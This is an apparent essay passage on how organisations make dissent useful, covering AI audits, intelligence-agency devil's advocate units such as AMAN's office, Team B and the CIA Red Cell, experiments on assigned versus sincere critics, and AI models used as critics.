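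Audits can also give false assurance. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts 14 days before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Many people take a clean report to mean that a company is sound, but an audit tests whether accounts follow the rules, not whether a bank could survive a run. Similarly, an AI audit of one version of a model could mislead users of the next. In Gujarat, plants had to pay for the old audits even though they were so unreliable that the regulator hardly read them.

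The shortage of qualified people may be the most serious obstacle. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and developers compete for the same people. Suppose a law required 50 audits a year, and each took ten experts three months. The audits would need 125 experts working full time. If only 40 were available, they could do 16 audits properly, and companies would have to get the other 34 from anyone willing to sign a report. If the law required only four audits a year, ten experts would be enough. Illinois limits its requirement to major frontier developers, which keeps the number of audits low but leaves out most companies that build products on their models, such as a vendor of dosing software for hospitals.

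## Official dissent in intelligence agencies

An employee at a dosing software vendor who already suspects a flaw might be an auditor's best source, but employees often have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose, using invented figures, that an intelligence analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the agency is wrong to rule out an attack, and a 20% chance that leaders would act on an objection. If correcting the error is worth $50 million to the country, objecting is worth $3 million on average. But objecting costs the analyst $20,000 in lost promotion prospects, and brings a $50,000 reward only if events prove the analyst right. The average reward is $15,000, which is less than the $20,000 loss, so the analyst says nothing.

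An enemy who sees that its target is ready may call off the attack, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. But analysts who are wrong along with all their colleagues rarely suffer for it. Intelligence agencies have tried to solve this problem by paying people to disagree, and later inquiries opened some of the files.

### Israel's devil's advocate

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on October 6, 1973, although Israeli military intelligence (AMAN) had seen many signs that it was coming. AMAN considered war improbable, and no other agency gave the country's leaders a competing assessment. After an official inquiry, AMAN set up a devil's advocate office to argue against the agency's conclusions.

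*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) described experienced officers, respected by the analysts, who sent memos directly to AMAN's director and all major decision-makers. They wrote about disasters that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any other analyst could write a "different opinion" memo, but few did, and Kuperwasser suggested this might be because official assessments already included their views. He had run AMAN's research division until 2006, so he was describing criticism of his own staff.

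By 2023 the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024). Even so, in the weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, the unit's head challenged the prevailing belief that the group wanted calm in Gaza. He sent memos to senior military and political leaders on September 21 and 26 and made the same case at meetings on September 26 and 27, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

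Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger office would have changed the leaders' minds. But the office's small size and limited access may have weakened its case. Its head argued mainly from regional politics, such as Israel's talks with Saudi Arabia. AMAN also had a captured Hamas attack plan and reports from border sentries who had watched Hamas rehearse. A commander threatened one of the sentries with a court-martial. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post points out that the office worked mostly from summaries instead of raw intelligence, so it depended on the interpretations it was supposed to challenge. Its staff also depended on the head of AMAN for promotion.

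### Team B

American agencies set out their joint judgement on a major question in a National Intelligence Estimate. In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Ford thought these Estimates understated Soviet nuclear forces, and asked for a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, then examined the same secret data as the agencies' analysts.

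The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that the two panels on technical questions had made a constructive contribution. The third panel, on Soviet objectives, included only one segment of opinion, which the committee said had predetermined the result. The agencies added to the problem by sending fairly junior specialists to debate the panel's prestigious members. The panel's instructions, which appear in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), were to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the Estimates assumed. This was a weak test, because capable people can make a good case for many false claims.

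The Team B panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed one in secret. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that a Soviet first strike would have had a highly uncertain outcome and probably couldn't have brought political gains. A CIA review in 1989 found that even the official Estimates had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise between 1974 and 1986, so Team B had been wrong to push for higher estimates.

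Two senators defended the Team B exercise in 1978. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics, since the aim was to find out why earlier Estimates had been too low. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge an analysis without asking whether it was right, and he could point to the Estimates' repeated underestimates of how many missiles the Soviets would build. Wallop's test is the right one, but Team B fails it. Using both hawkish and dovish critics would have shown how much the conclusions depended on who drew them.

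### The CIA's Red Cell

Colby wanted some kind of devil's advocate after the surprise of the October 1973 war. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how Colby's managers responded. Some thought playing a role would push people towards extreme positions. Others asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a warning that its own author might not believe. An internal study found that managers were most willing to accept the forms of devil's advocacy least likely to have any real effect. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal, under which an advocate would review only papers that were controversial, unusually important or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

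The CIA got a permanent unit for official dissent only after another disaster, the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two days later, its director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally. The cell's papers are meant to provoke thought and don't represent the agency's official view. In March 2003, for example, the cell considered what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile.

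Marchio considers the Red Cell a success, but papers about what might happen are difficult to score. The unit did not prevent the CIA from misjudging Iraq's weapons a year after its creation, although it was not responsible for checking that judgement.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Part of the evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, but their department still agreed that the nuclear programme had restarted. Only the State Department's small intelligence bureau rejected that conclusion, calling the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment" in a passage reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment.

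Iraq had no active nuclear programme, and in 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee sided with the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau had three advantages over a lone CIA analyst: it answered to the Secretary of State, its staff could draw on the Energy Department's expertise, and the rules let any agency record its disagreement in the National Intelligence Estimate. However, the bureau wrongly accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

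President Bush received a one-page summary that included the disagreement over the tubes, according to the National Journal (2006). The public version of the Estimate left out the dissents and turned several cautious judgements into statements of fact, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) showed. Members of Congress could read the full version before voting on the war, but reportedly no more than six senators did. The bureau had more influence when it reviewed a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. It objected to 38 claims, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them, but Powell kept the claim about the tubes.

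### What American law has required since 2004

After these failures, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The act requires the director to assign someone to ensure that the agencies conduct alternative analysis, or "red team" analysis, where appropriate. The director must also assign someone to review whether finished reports are objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources.

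In 2005, a presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure recommended formal groups of contrarians who were "licensed to be troublesome". With Team B in mind, it warned that these groups shouldn't argue only for a harder line.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, turned the law into standards for individual reports. Analysts must explain how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, express uncertainty and assess plausible alternatives. The duty to consider alternatives matters most when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would do great damage. The directive has the advantage of applying to every analyst, but an analyst can satisfy it by adding a paragraph about an alternative that nobody takes seriously, and no reader has to respond.

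### Dissent in 2025 and 2026

These duties depend on the people who enforce them. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the Estimates, concluded that Venezuela's government probably wasn't directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. This contradicted the Trump administration's legal case for deporting alleged members. The next month the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the motive, other analysts could see that the two were dismissed after the council reached a conclusion that was inconvenient for the administration.

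That August, Gabbard announced she would cut her office by more than 40% and closed the group that produced its long-range forecasts. Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) reports that the office's critics had long considered it bloated. A smaller office could still do the alternative analysis that the law requires, but with fewer people.

In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports that he said fell short of the analytic standards (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked the 19 from hundreds, much as its predecessor had criticized the Estimates before Team B. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of them, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and found its analysis strong. Reviewing old reports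 can expose real bias, but a board chosen by the president cannot easily show that it picked reports for poor analysis rather than for their conclusions.

Israel's military intelligence directorate, AMAN, strengthened its devil's advocate office after October 7, but a contributor to The Jerusalem Post wants an independent body outside the defence establishment.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

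Experiments suggest that an assigned critic is better than none but worse than someone who really disagrees. In studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had small groups discuss a personal injury case. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced an assigned devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. People who faced a devil's advocate also tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

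Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members truly disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate helped less. In a 2006 experiment with 135 groups, Schulz-Hardt's team gave each member different information about four job candidates, so that a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate.

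Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis compared two formal methods of dissent with giving people an expert's plan. Devil's advocacy, which criticises the plan, led to better decisions, but dialectical inquiry, which sets a complete counterplan against it, had no reliable advantage. In an experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, both methods produced better recommendations than seeking consensus, but people in the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. This helps explain why organisations let such methods lapse.

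Most of these groups consisted of strangers working on a single case, whereas a sincere dissenter in an agency has to keep working with the people they contradicted. Sincere dissenters can also be wrong, as Team B was.

### Testing structured techniques

Agencies also teach analysts to question their own conclusions. The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

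In 2019, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts, randomly assigning half to use it. Analysts trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a 2018 study, David Mandel and colleagues found that analysts using the method were slightly less accurate than those using no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, reducing the average error by 61%.

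Hanauer and Connell cite a more favourable RAND study, in which intelligence reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. But considering more outcomes doesn't make a forecast more accurate, and the analysts who chose to use the techniques may have been more careful to begin with.

### AI as a devil's advocate

By early 2025 the CIA had built a chatbot that let analysts question simulated versions of foreign leaders. *On Red Team's Closure*, a blog post by logos52, argues that AI can now produce in minutes the alternative views that once took weeks of workshops, and that the scarce resource is the judgement to tell which of them matter.

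An AI critic can dissent without risking a promotion, and people may find it easier to take criticism from a machine than from a rival. In a 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, a language model that argued against another AI's recommendations showed some promise in helping groups decide when to rely on those recommendations. But such a model supplies arguments, not new evidence about what a foreign army is doing. If it works from the agency's summaries, it will miss what they omit, and several models may miss the same things. It is also an assigned critic, and assigned critics did worse in Nemeth's experiments.

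AI would help more if it pointed people to overlooked evidence. A Jerusalem Post contributor wants the proposed Israeli body to use AI to search raw data from every agency. Such a search might connect a sentry's report with a captured plan, and a person could then check both documents.

### What makes dissent useful

Access to raw evidence lets a critic find mistakes that argument alone would not reveal. Before the Iraq war, American analysts thought they were seeing more activity around suspected chemical weapons. In fact, surveillance aircraft were flying more often and taking more pictures of the same thing, as a member of the presidential commission explained in the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. Someone reading only the finished assessment could not have noticed the error.

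Critics also need careers that don't depend on the people they criticise. Staff in the State Department's bureau had this independence from the CIA, while those in AMAN's office always depended on AMAN. A fixed term followed by a guaranteed post elsewhere would help, though the dismissals in 2025 showed that rules inside an agency offer little protection against its political leaders.

Dissent is informative only if it is selective. Suppose 5% of an agency's judgements are wrong. If its devil's advocate objects to all of them, a judgement that draws an objection still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the advocate objects to 60% of the wrong judgements and 10% of the right ones, that chance rises to 24%, which is a good reason to look again. An office whose job is to oppose everything can still give useful warnings if it distinguishes them from objections made as an exercise. One of Colby's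 deputies suggested in 1974 that artificial dissents should be clearly labelled, so that readers would know when a dissent was sincere.

Finally, someone must have a duty to answer the warning. The Israeli memos of September 2023 reached the right people, who could ignore them without immediate consequences. A rule could require the head of the agency to reply in writing within a week, explaining which evidence contradicts the warning and what would change the agency's assessment. A stubborn leader could still ignore the warning, but doing so would be riskier because a later inquiry could read the reply. The duty would have to be limited to warnings that a named person had signed. An agency that had to answer every objection an AI model could generate would soon be overwhelmed, as curl's maintainers were by AI-generated bug reports.
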